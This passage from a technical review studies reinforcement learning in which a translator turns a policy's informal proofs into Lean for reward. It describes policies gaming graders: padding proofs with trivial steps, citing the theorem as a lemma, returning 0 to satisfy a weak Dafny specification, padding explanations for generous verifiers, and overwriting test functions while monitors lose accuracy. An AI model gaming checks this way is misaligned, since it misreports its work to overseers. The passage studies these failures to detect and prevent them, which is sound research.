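| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 1.2 | 7.4–12.7 | 8.2 | 5.0–7.4 |
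| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 1.2 | 2.5–4.1 | 4.4 | 2.0–3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2 | 18.9–22.5 | 26.4 | 23.6–24.6 |
| ProofBridge | 21.3 | 17.6–19.7 | 13.4 | 12.6–15.2 |
| ProofFlow | 9.0 | 6.1–9.8 | 10.8 | 8.0–13.0 |

On miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 1.2% on the original texts and 12.7% on Qwen's free paraphrases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores ranged from 17.2% to 22.5%. On MATH-500, both models did best on the original texts. No style was best for every model, so the style a policy learned would depend on its translator and the problems it was trained on.

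DeepSeek's jump calls for some caution. Nearly all of it came from compilation, which rose from 5.7% to 28.7%, while the share of proofs that the judge matched to the text stayed at 40.2%. In the same researchers' test with edited proofs, changing a single number, which hardly affects the style, also raised DeepSeek's compilation rate on miniF2F, to 18.3%. Either this model reacts strongly to tiny changes, or something other than style lowered its score on the original texts.

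A reward from Lean would also depend on whether the translation compiles, not on the judge's opinion of it, and one can improve while the other worsens. With Qwen's numbered steps, the share of miniF2F texts for which Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B's translation compiled rose from 38.5% to 45.9%, but the share of fully correct translations fell from 9.4% to 8.6%. The compilation check allowed `sorry`, which a proper reward would not. If the pattern held with `sorry` disallowed, training would push a policy toward a style that this model translates less faithfully.

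Each model translated each text only once in the main experiment, so some of the differences are due to chance. Gui and colleagues therefore sampled eight translations per text from three of the models. For ProofBridge on miniF2F, two translations of the same text differed in full correctness 18.4% of the time, and translations of two differently worded versions differed 20.1% of the time.

Disagreement rates understate the effect of style. If one wording succeeds with probability p and another with probability q, translations of the two wordings disagree more often than translations of a single wording by (p − q)², on average. Across the three models and both problem sets, this excess ranged from 0.002 to 0.017, which corresponds to root-mean-square differences of roughly 4 to 13 percentage points between two wordings of the same problem. Much of this difference cancels out when averaged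 across problems because different problems favor different styles. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so it responds to the full difference, but a policy can learn a general habit only from the part that many problems share.

### Changes of a few words

Much smaller changes in wording can also affect whether the Lean code compiles. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, reworded theorem statements with fixed rules, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever", and left all formulas unchanged. Average compilation rates for four OpenAI models changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, but results for individual statements changed much more. On a set of 324 undergraduate theorems, o4-mini's code compiled for about 40 of the original wordings and 39 of the reworded ones, but for both versions of only 22 theorems. Random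 sampling probably doesn't explain this, because the models returned identical output when the researchers repeated a request.

When both translations compiled, they were usually almost the same code, so wording mainly affected whether the translator produced valid Lean. The paper's headline figure, that 19% to 56% of pairs had equivalent translations, is harder to interpret. The paper's definition of equivalence requires both translations to compile, which happened in at most 21% of pairs for any model.

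In one example, replacing "Prove that" with "We show that" changed the theorem. The problem is to show that for n > 1 the residue classes modulo n are not a group under multiplication. From the original wording, OpenAI's o3 produced the first of these propositions, and from the new wording the second:

```
¬ Nonempty (Group (ZMod n))
∃ a : ZMod n, ∀ b, a * b ≠ 1
```

The first statement is false in Lean because `Group (ZMod n)` covers every possible group operation on the residue classes, not just addition. The second, which Feng and colleagues count as an error because it is weaker, is true, with a = 0, and is close to what a mathematician would actually prove. In a training loop, changing "Prove that" to "We show that" would have turned an impossible reward into an easy one here.

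In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2025) produced paraphrases by having language models describe the formal statements in English, so the prose followed the structure of the code. With paraphrases written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of Claude's own first attempts that compiled in Lean rose from 37.5% to 47.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's share fell from 9.7% to 7.0%. These changes may not be due to wording alone, because a description of the formal statement can include details that the original English left out.

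### Forms the adaptation could take

Somebody else chose the paraphrases in these experiments, but a policy in training would find its own and could change more than the phrasing. Here are four forms this could take, all with invented examples.

- *Prose that mirrors Lean syntax.* A textbook might prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing, "Let m = 2a and n = 2b. Then m + n = 2(a + b)." A policy could write, "Obtain a with h1 : m = 2 * a and b with h2 : n = 2 * b. Use a + b. Rewrite with h1 and h2, then ring." The argument is the same, but it is hard going for anyone who doesn't know Lean.
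- *Library lemmas in place of reasoning.* To prove that there are infinitely many primes, a policy could write, "For every n there is a prime p ≥ n, by `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`." The citation is correct, but the lemma is the theorem itself, so the text contains no argument.
- *Trivial steps that one automatic tactic closes.* Suppose the reward is the share of steps that pass. A proof with four steps, one of them wrong, earns 75%. If the policy adds six steps such as "n + 0 = n" and "n ≤ n + 1", nine out of ten pass and the same proof earns 90%.
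- *Claims restated in an easier form.* To prove that √(5 + 2√6) = √2 + √3, a policy could write, "It is enough to show that the squares are equal." This is valid because both sides are positive, and it leaves the translator with simple algebra.

Text that includes the right lemma names might earn more reward because it could help the translator avoid names that don't exist in mathlib. Feng and colleagues found that such names caused 34% to 50% of the failures they classified on the undergraduate theorems. One example is `SimpleGroup`, where the library has `IsSimpleGroup`.

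A policy could also anticipate how correct Lean normally differs from prose. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) collects 4,076 such differences from 832 Lean projects, including changed definitions, stronger hypotheses, split arguments and added lemmas. If the policy made these changes in the prose, the translator would have less to work out. But the gain may be small, since telling a model in advance how the Lean would differ barely helped it write the code.

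### What readers gain and lose

Some researchers deliberately rewrite proofs to suit Lean, which suggests what a policy might learn to do. In *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to make proofs "Lean-friendly" before translating them. Their system proved 69.2% of 227 miniF2F problems with rewriting and 62.1% without it. The seven-point gain is not purely an effect of style, because the version with rewriting had slightly more attempts per step and the rewriting also replaced proofs that weren't rigorous.

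Several of their rules would help human readers too. The model removes remarks with no logical content, replaces "similarly" and "obviously" with explicit reasoning, and spells out what an induction or a proof by contradiction assumes and concludes. In an example about cube roots, the rewritten proof adds the steps that turn 64 into 4³ and then take the root. A mathematician may find the extra detail tedious, but it gives a student more to check and makes an error easier to locate.

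Other changes replace an argument with one that suits Lean. In one problem, m and n have greatest common divisor 6 and least common multiple 126, and the goal is to show that m + n is at least 60. The Lean-friendly proof supposes that m + n < 60 and leaves Lean to enumerate all the pairs, of which there are up to 3,600 because both numbers are below 60. By hand, the problem takes two lines. Since the greatest common divisor is 6, m = 6a and n = 6b, where a and b have no common factor above 1. The product mn is 6 × 126 = 756, so ab = 21. The only possibilities are 1 and 21 or 3 and 7, so m + n is either 132 or 60.

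The enumeration is correct and Lean can run it, but it doesn't explain why 60 is the minimum, and hardly anyone would check it by hand. Wang and colleagues remark about a similar proof that the search is small for a machine but huge for a human. Whether the written version is sound depends on the intended reader. A reader with a computer can treat "checking all pairs shows that none works" as a routine instruction, but to a reader without one it is an unsupported claim. A policy that drifts toward such claims is writing proofs that are less sound by the second reader's standard.

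Prose that resembles Lean could help a mathematician who audits proofs next to their Lean code, since comparing the two line by line would make a charitable translation easier to spot. But a student who has never used Lean would first have to learn what "obtain" and "use" mean. A fair test of readability would give readers proofs from early and late in a training run, some with planted errors, and measure how often and how quickly they find the errors without seeing any Lean.

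### When a useful style becomes exploitation

A style that helps correct proofs pass can also help wrong ones. Training still favors correct proofs if the policy can write them in that style and they pass most often. But some arguments may not fit the style, such as a geometric proof whose main idea has no counterpart in mathlib. On such problems, if wrong proofs in the favored style pass more often than correct ones in ordinary prose, training will gradually replace the correct proofs with wrong ones.

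The policy can also keep using a habit where it is no longer valid. Suppose it has learned to prove equations by comparing squares, and it claims that √(5 − 2√6) = √2 − √3. The squares are equal, but the left side is positive and the right side is negative, so the claim is false. If the policy's text helps determine the theorem, a translator that formalizes only the equality of the squares will produce a valid proof, and the policy will earn a reward. If the theorem is fixed as the original equation, no valid proof exists, so the policy earns no reward.

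Padding becomes exploitation when it makes up for a wrong step. If the one wrong step in ten is the proof's main idea, the nine verified steps are worthless. A library citation becomes exploitation when it replaces the argument, as the bare mention of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality does.

Older work on translation between human languages shows how far training can move a text from ordinary prose when the text's only purpose is to help a second model. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained one small network to translate French captions into English and another to translate that English into German. The first network's reward was the probability that the second assigned to the correct German caption. They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5,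 while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. The English messages also grew so long and repetitive that the researchers had to cap their length. In the same setup, a baseline in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) gained 11.3 points in German and lost 10.2 in English.

Most of the gain in German was possible without damaging the English. When Lee and colleagues trained only the second network and left the first alone, the German score reached 22.4. Letting the English change too raised the German score by about two more points but lowered the English score by nearly fifteen. Adding a reward for text to which a language model assigned high probability brought English back to 21.6 and raised German further, to 26.9. A corresponding reward for natural mathematical prose might therefore limit Lean-like phrasing without lowering acceptance. The analogy is loose,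 since both networks were training at once and no proof checker was involved.

Natural wording doesn't guarantee the right content, though. Lee and colleagues give an example of a message that should mention two elephants and a lion but is instead a fluent sentence about democracy. They got better results by also rewarding messages that matched the image behind the caption, which raised the English score to 23.7. A proof has no image to match, so a reward for fluent mathematics would not penalize a proof that is fluent but wrong.

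## What training runs have shown

To show that a policy exploits its translator, researchers would have to train the policy in the full loop, with a separate translator and Lean, and measure soundness throughout. Several experiments include some of these parts, but none includes all. For example, the runs by Moya and colleagues showed how fast an accepted error can spread, but used neither a translator nor Lean.

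In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, the PRoSFI method rewards a policy for reasoning that passes a formal check, but the policy writes the formal steps itself. *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (Leang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate translator and Lean, but the models it trains don't write the solutions that Lean checks. Tan's policy writes Dafny programs, so there is no prose to translate. Neither *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* nor *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof assistant, but both train policies against faulty graders and compare the reward with a better measure of quality.

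| Experiment | What reads or translates the text | What decides the reward | Does the policy train on its own scored texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRoSFI | The policy writes its own formal steps | A formal prover | Yes |
| Leang and colleagues | GPT-4o translates solutions | Lean | No |
| Tan | Nothing, because the policy writes code | Dafny | Yes |
| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | A program or language model lists the reasons given | A formula, exact or deliberately faulty | Yes |
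| Mahmoud and colleagues | A language model reads the answer | The same model's judgments | Yes |

### A policy that writes its own formal steps

PRoSFI uses logic problems that give every premise and answer option in both English and Lean syntax, so the statement doesn't need to be translated. In one problem, Hattie has moral courage, everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and if Hattie stands up for hers, she gains community respect. The question is whether "Hattie does not gain community respect" is true.

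The policy, a model with 7 billion parameters called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first reasons in prose. It then writes a list of formal steps. Each step has a label, the earlier facts it depends on (at most four), a conclusion in Lean syntax and the rule of logic that it applies. For Hattie, one step concludes that she stands up for her principles and the next that she gains respect. A formal prover tests whether each conclusion follows from the facts listed for it. The reward has four levels:

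- 1 if the answer is correct and every step passes;
- 0.3 if the answer is correct but some step fails;
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is correct;
- 0 if the format is wrong.

A correct answer with a bad step still earns 0.3, which weakens the incentive less than it seems to. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if every answer in a group is correct, a difference between 0.3 and 1 has the same effect as a difference between 0 and 1.

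The problems came from ProverQA, which has 1,500 computer-generated problems in three levels of difficulty. After removing problems whose answer was "uncertain", the researchers trained on 769 and kept 64 of each difficulty for testing. They also generated 128 harder problems, called ProverQA-Extra. They sampled 16 answers to every test problem. A reasoning path counted as sound if the final answer was correct and a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the reasoning valid.

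| Training | Hard: correct answers | Hard: sound | Extra: correct answers | Extra: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer | 91.31% | 21.97% | 86.96% | 11.87% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.29% | 33.11% | 83.15% | 10.45% |
| PRoSFI | 92.97% | 76.07% | 91.94% | 56.10% |

Before training, the model answered 46.0% of the hard problems correctly, with sound reasoning in 9.0% of cases. PRoSFI therefore raised soundness by 67 percentage points, while the final-answer reward raised it by 13. On Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth, soundness was also higher with PRoSFI than with the final-answer reward, by 21 to 35 points depending on the number of characters.

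The model trained on final answers concluded that a character called Miracle is not self-centered, and therefore selfless, from the premise that she is community-oriented. This doesn't follow from the premises, though it sounds reasonable. In PRoSFI, the policy would have to name the premises behind such an inference, and the prover would reject it.

These results are good evidence that a formal check can improve written reasoning, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward, because PRoSFI also prompts the model to write small steps with explicit premises. A run with the same prompt and a final-answer reward would have shown how much the format contributes on its own.

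### Full reward without sound prose

The PRoSFI paper warns that a full reward doesn't guarantee soundness, because the formal steps may not cover all of the reasoning. For example, the policy could write, "Hattie is brave, and brave people are always popular, so she gains respect," then list two valid formal steps that don't contain this argument, and still get a reward of 1.

A PRoSFI policy can thus correct errors from its prose when it writes the formal steps. In one respect, this makes the reward easier to exploit than one from a separate translator, because the policy can improve the formal steps without improving the prose. Soundness still rose, possibly because the policy writes the prose first and a sound argument makes the formal steps easier to write.

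Calculating how often unsound prose earned a full reward requires knowing how many outputs earned that reward and how many of those were sound. The paper defines a "reward hit rate" for the first number but doesn't report it for PRoSFI in the main text or the appendices. It reports only that full reward correlated more strongly with soundness than a correct answer did.

The researchers also read ten PRoSFI outputs by hand to check the judge. Five contained an invalid deduction, three were completely correct, and two had minor faults, such as the wrong name for a rule. The judge was nearly always right, if slightly too strict. Five invalid arguments in ten would be more than expected on the hard problems but unremarkable on ProverQA-Extra, and the paper doesn't specify which set the outputs came from. It also doesn't report whether any of the five earned a full reward, which would be direct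 evidence of false acceptance.

In the comparison where the policy wrote a complete Lean proof after its prose, only 13.77% of outputs on the hard problems and 4.35% on ProverQA-Extra earned the full reward. Most of the proofs that compiled were a single line, such as a call to the automatic simplification tactic `simp`, so they provide little evidence about the written argument.

According to the paper's text, direct Lean training lowered both answer accuracy and soundness relative to training with the final-answer reward. But the paper's results table shows this drop only on ProverQA-Extra. On the hard problems, both measures were higher with direct Lean training, soundness by 11 points.

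On the hard problems, 33.11% of outputs were sound, but only 13.77% earned the full reward. By the earlier formula S = A − F + M, the sound outputs that missed the full reward outnumbered the false acceptances by an amount equal to about 19% of all outputs. If the judge's labels are roughly right, this reward's main fault was not giving full reward to sound prose.

### A separate translator that prepares training data

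The 2025 system by Leang and colleagues predates MAGENTA and, unlike it, produces training data. GPT-4o wrote new problems modeled on two collections, GSM8K and MATH. Two versions of GPT-4o then solved each problem, and GPT-4o translated the solutions into Lean. The possible results for each solution were "verified", "false" and "error" (the Lean code didn't run properly).

At first, 60% of the translations ran. When one failed, the system sent the code and Lean's error message back to GPT-4o for another attempt. After up to five rounds, 87% ran. In a sample of ten cases, the errors usually came from invalid syntax or a wrong theorem or tactic, and took one or two further rounds to fix. The 87% includes solutions that the system judged false, so it is not a pass rate.

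This retry loop is safer than one that continues until the proof passes, because a verdict of "false" ends it. But the protection depends on telling a false step from badly written code, and Lean usually returns an error message for both. If the system mistook a false step for a coding error, it would prompt GPT-4o to fix the code, and the translator could then repair the solution.

The verdicts on the two solutions to a problem determined how the system used them:

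| First solution | Second solution | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Verified | Examples to imitate in supervised fine-tuning |
| Verified | False | A pair for direct preference optimization |
| False | False | Discarded |

The finished dataset had 2,562 examples for fine-tuning and 473 pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Leang and colleagues call the method "reinforcement learning from theorem prover feedback", but they built the dataset before training began. The models they trained, including Llama and Mistral models, never had their own solutions translated into Lean. A model could learn from a wrong solution that had passed the prover's check, but it couldn't discover which other texts would pass.

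Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's final-answer accuracy on GSM8K from 82.38% to 83.75% but lowered Mistral-7B's from 37.36% to 36.52%. When Llama was only fine-tuned to imitate solutions, it made little difference whether Lean had verified them. Llama scored 81.55% after fine-tuning on verified solutions and 80.87% after fine-tuning on rejected ones, both below its score before training. The improvement appeared when DPO trained Llama to prefer verified solutions over rejected ones. None of these scores measures whether the written reasoning became more or less sound.

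To check the translation of the questions, the system had GPT-4o translate each formal question back into English, and a second call compared the result with the original. About 10% of the samples failed this comparison, and another 13% failed earlier, when the system tried to formalize the question. The system did not check the solutions this way, although a translator can correct mistakes in a solution just as well as in a question.

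A mathematics graduate checked 54 of the system's verdicts by hand. As labeled, the table of results shows that 5 of the 37 verified solutions were wrong (14%) and that the system accepted 26% of the wrong solutions. But the table's row and column labels seem to be swapped. The table also gives results for a language-model judge, apparently on the same 54 solutions, so the number of correct solutions should be the same for both. It is the same only if the labels are exchanged. With that change, 3 of 35 verified solutions were wrong (9%), and the system accepted 18% of the wrong solutions.

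One of the false acceptances involves a word problem about Sara, who is saving for a bicycle. She can work up to 15 hours a week in a cafe for $12 an hour and up to 10 hours tutoring for $8 an hour, and she plans to split her hours equally between the jobs. The solution halves both limits, giving her 7.5 hours in the cafe and 5 hours of tutoring, which is not an equal split. It correctly calculates her pay for these hours as $90 and $40, and concludes that she needs eight weeks. The annotator's answer was 2.75 weeks, apparently based on ten hours in each job.

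A translator could render every calculation in this solution exactly, and Lean would accept them all. The mistake is in how the solution models the problem, so Lean can catch it only if the formal code includes the relationship between the two. The system did better on a problem about a handyman's earnings, where it rejected a solution that subtracted $150 for supplies twice. Each calculation in that solution was also correct, so the check must have covered more than the arithmetic.

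### Programs that satisfy weak specifications

In Tan's experiments, the dataset supplied a formal specification for every program, as in a loop where somebody sets the theorem before training. The policy, again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 618 programming problems. A program earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. The rise from 2.2% to 58.1% is therefore in average reward on test problems. The share of verified programs at the peak must have been between 53% and 58%, depending on how many of the others compiled.

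The reward function also blocked obvious cheating by comparing the program's conditions with the original ones and rejecting commands that switch verification off. The policy could still earn the full reward when the specification was too weak. In a problem about packing cowbells, the only condition on the result was that it must not be negative, so the policy returned 0 without solving the problem.

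Another specification, for a problem about the remaining area of a farm, leaked its answer. It defined a function `RemainingFarmArea` that computed a × b − a − b + 1 and required the program's result to equal the function's output. The policy called this function and got the correct answer without working out the formula itself. This is like proving a theorem by citing a library lemma identical to it.

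Both programs also pass the thesis's test for "strict success", which requires only that the policy leave the specification unchanged and use no forbidden commands, so the "hack rate" would not count them. Tan found them by reading the outputs for five test problems at successive points in training. Those outputs became shorter and more alike, which also suggests that the policy was settling on a few low-effort patterns. The outputs show how the policy earned undeserved rewards, but five problems are too few to estimate how often it did so.

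It is also unclear whether the policy became worse at the intended task. It almost never produced a verified program at the start, so it had little ability to lose, and some of its later successes may have been real.

Tan then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate each specification for faithfulness, leakage and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a wider collection. In a new run on these tasks, the average test reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Weak specifications may not account for the whole difference from 0.581, because the filter also removed easy tasks, and the new run drew problems from other sources and used a different output format.

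A translator that writes the formal theorem could produce both kinds of weakness. If it turned the cowbell problem into "the answer is not negative", Lean would accept a proof about 0 just as Dafny accepted the program. The policy might also learn which wording leads to such theorems, which it couldn't do when the specifications were fixed.

### Random errors and generous errors

A translator's errors can be random, or they can systematically give a text more credit than it deserves. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares similar kinds of error in a setting where a program can compute the true score of every text. The task is to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can test them to determine exactly which features decide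 the outcome.

The policy's explanation names the features it considers responsible. The true score is high if the explanation names the decisive features and leaves out irrelevant ones. After initial training on examples, a model with about 4 billion parameters scored 0.731 on access rules it had not seen. The researchers then trained it for 150 steps against different rewards while recording the true score. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

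| Reward during training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| 5% extraction noise | 0.821 |
| 15% extraction noise | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% extraction noise | 0.641 |
| Features extracted by Claude Haiku | 0.865 |
| Generous: named features only have to be sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Generous: no deduction for irrelevant features | 0.692 |

Extraction noise adds errors to the step that identifies which features the explanation names. With 15% noise, the verifier misreads each of the ten features with 15% probability, so it gets at least one wrong in about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85^10). This resembles a translator that drops or adds steps at random. The policy still improved with 5% noise, but it ended below its starting score with 15% or more.

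During that decline, the noisy reward fell even faster than the true score. This was therefore not reward hacking, and a trainer would have noticed that something was wrong. Stability also depended on the training algorithm. Without a limit on the size of updates, a run with 15% noise collapsed to a true score of 0.083.

The first generous verifier checks whether the named features determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so the policy learned to pad its explanations with them. In one run, the average number of features rose from 5.1 to 8.6, and a typical late explanation named eight features when only three mattered. At the end of the other run, the verifier's score on unseen access rules was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667.

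The damage was about as large as with 15% noise, but it didn't show in the reported reward. Charitable translation resembles the generous verifier, because it gives flawed texts more credit than they deserve. If a translator makes both random and charitable errors, a falling acceptance rate may reveal the random ones, but charitable errors can still be present when the rate rises.

In the run closest to using a learned translator, Claude Haiku, rather than a program, read each explanation and listed the features it named. The final true score was 0.865, close to the average of 0.871 with the exact reward. This shows that training against a learned reader doesn't always lead to exploitation, although it was a single run of 150 steps. Haiku's task was also easier than translating into Lean. It had to list what a text named, and nothing in the setup favored a list that would pass a check.

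Another run tested the earlier argument that a policy can't exploit a reward that is the same for every text. The verifier in this run checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision, and almost all explanations did. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the answers in a group got the same reward, so the policy learned nothing. The policy's true score fell from 0.731 to 0.714, which is within the margin of error.

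When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models, the sufficiency reward again did worse than the exact one in all ten comparisons, clearly in seven. But the difference was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations the study tested accounts for the drop. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size can't be carried over even to a similar model, let alone to mathematical proofs.

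### Undeserved new credit

Few settings offer an exact true score, so for open questions in medicine and science, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the training reward with the judgments of stronger models. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A language model, the training verifier, decided which criteria the policy's answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers by the same criteria, but its judgments did not affect training.

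They wanted to know how much of what the policy had *just learned* to get credit for was undeserved. Every 25 training iterations, they tested the policy on 300 questions in each field and calculated

E(t) = Σ w · N(t) · J(t) / Σ w · N(t).

The sums run over all criteria, and w is a criterion's weight. N(t) is 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion at checkpoint t but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J(t) is 1 if all three panel members reject it. E(t) is therefore the share of newly earned credit that all three panel members reject.

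| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then leveled off. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. If HealthBench is taken as the true reward, this meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. The policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training.

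The verifier's mistakes also resemble those of a charitable translator. In 34.6% of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the verifier treated something implicit as if the answer had stated it. In about half of these cases, it inferred a claim that the answer never made, much as a translator fills a gap in a proof. In another 36.0%, the answer met only part of the criterion, and in the remaining 29.4%, the verifier matched the answer to the criterion too loosely.

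These proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both verifiers, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes. Training produced more errors of the same kinds instead of new kinds. If translators behave similarly, tests on fixed inputs can show which errors a policy is likely to exploit, but not how common those errors will become.

Even with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the model before training. After training, answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics, like the weak Dafny specifications, left out part of what people wanted.

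### Measuring undeserved credit for translated proofs

The same measure could work for a translator, with problems in place of rubric criteria. Researchers would set aside a fixed group of test problems and have the policy write a proof of each at every checkpoint. The translator and Lean would process these proofs exactly as in training. A proof would count as newly accepted if it passed and the previous checkpoint's proof of the same problem did not. Qualified readers would then judge the informal proof without seeing the Lean code, using a standard for acceptable gaps that they had set in advance.

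Suppose Lean accepts proofs for 60 of 200 problems at one checkpoint and 80 at the next, with 32 problems newly solved and 12 lost. If readers reject 8 of the 32 new proofs, 25% of the new credit is undeserved. If they reject 18 of 30 new proofs later in the run, that share has risen to 60%. They only have to read about 30 proofs at each checkpoint instead of every accepted one.

Because translation is random, some problems will appear newly accepted even if the policy never changes. If each proof passes half the time, this will happen for a quarter of the problems at every checkpoint (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). Researchers could reduce this effect by translating each proof several times and using the majority result. They could also use the measure for two sets of proofs from an unchanged policy as a baseline. Random variation in answers may also have affected the percentages that Mahmoud and colleagues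 report, so the increase during training is stronger evidence than the level at any one checkpoint.

Readers who reject a proof would also need to compare it with its Lean code afterwards, to tell whether the translator had repaired the argument or somebody had supplied a theorem weak enough for the flawed proof to establish.

Soundness can rise even when a high share of new credit is undeserved. In the earlier example where soundness rises from 36% to 48%, acceptance rises by 40 percentage points, and false acceptances account for 28 of them. If no problem loses its acceptance along the way, 70% of the new credit is undeserved. To measure soundness, the readers would also have to judge a random sample of all the policy's proofs, including those that Lean rejected.

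## Keeping the translator frozen

A trainer who knows that a translator repairs errors can retrain it, but has to decide when. A *frozen* translator stays the same throughout the policy's training. A *refreshed* translator stays the same until the trainer pauses the run, retrains the translator on texts that the policy has written, and continues. A *jointly trained* translator keeps changing as the policy does.

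Freezing has to cover everything that affects whether a text passes, including the translator's parameters, its prompt, the number of retries and the versions of Lean and mathlib. A translator on another company's servers may change whenever the company updates it, so a downloadable model is easier to freeze.

### What freezing offers

Freezing the translator keeps the meaning of the reward fixed throughout the run. If acceptance on the same problems rises from 40% to 60%, and the rise is too large for chance, the policy's texts must have changed. If the translator were trained jointly with the policy, the rise might only mean that the translator had learned to repair more of the policy's mistakes, because it too would be rewarded when its code passes.

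People can also audit a frozen translator once, before training, but reading a random sample of accepted texts is a weak audit. If one text in 1,000 contains an error that the translator reliably repairs, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing verifiers before training, which means feeding them many deliberately altered inputs to find wrong ones that pass. For a translator, these inputs could be proofs with changed signs, missing cases or undefined terms. The audit should give a separate acceptance rate for each kind of error, because the policy may later make one kind much more often than the others.

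### Why the audit goes out of date

A frozen translator repairs the same errors throughout training. The translator was frozen in the worked model with three kinds of text, but the unsound share of accepted texts still tripled because the policy wrote more of the texts that the translator repaired. That change could have been predicted from separate rates for each kind of error, but the effect of the policy starting to write texts unlike any in the audit could not.

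*Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. It concludes that audits on fixed texts may understate the errors a policy can exploit, but notes that researchers haven't measured this directly in reinforcement learning. The rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues support this conclusion. Before training, their weak verifier wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria, and no one could have predicted from that figure how far the undeserved share of new credit would later rise.

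*Steering RL Training* measured the accuracy of fixed monitors while a policy trained against them. The policy, Qwen3-4B, was learning to solve programming problems and could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its code. A language-model judge identified cheating with 67% accuracy on texts collected before training, but only about 50% during training. In runs where cheating became common, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. In the other runs, it fell slightly or rose. In one run, the policy's answers became much longer, and the judge was worse at detecting cheating in long answers. There were too few runs to establish that the policy had learned to evade the monitors.

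An inaccurate monitor was still useful there. The judge caught 85% to 95% of the cheating, and subtracting reward from the answers it flagged gave some protection. But the judge also flagged many honest answers, so the policy learned less about programming.

### How far a fixed reward can be pushed

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of what happens when a policy trains against a fixed learned reward. They studied instruction following, where a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model as the "gold standard" in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized policies against the smaller models, and recorded the policies' scores from both the smaller models and the gold standard.

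The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. With fitted constants a and b, which differ between the two methods, the formulas are

- best of n: R(d) = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

In the first method, the policy isn't trained. It generates n answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

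Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). It returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance, if the formula holds that far. The decline is therefore gradual, and a trainer who stops somewhat late loses only part of the gain.

Larger reward models and more training data both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests that a pilot run with a small policy could help choose the stopping point for a larger one. Two sizes are weak evidence, though, and a larger policy may be able to write kinds of flawed proof that a small one can't.

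Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. That explanation plausibly extends to translators, which are trained mostly on correct proofs. But Gao and colleagues' formulas may not fit translators, because a translator's reward is pass or fail and its errors come partly from instructions to produce working code.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move for a given amount of labeled data. In their theoretical model, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

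√min(log M, K),

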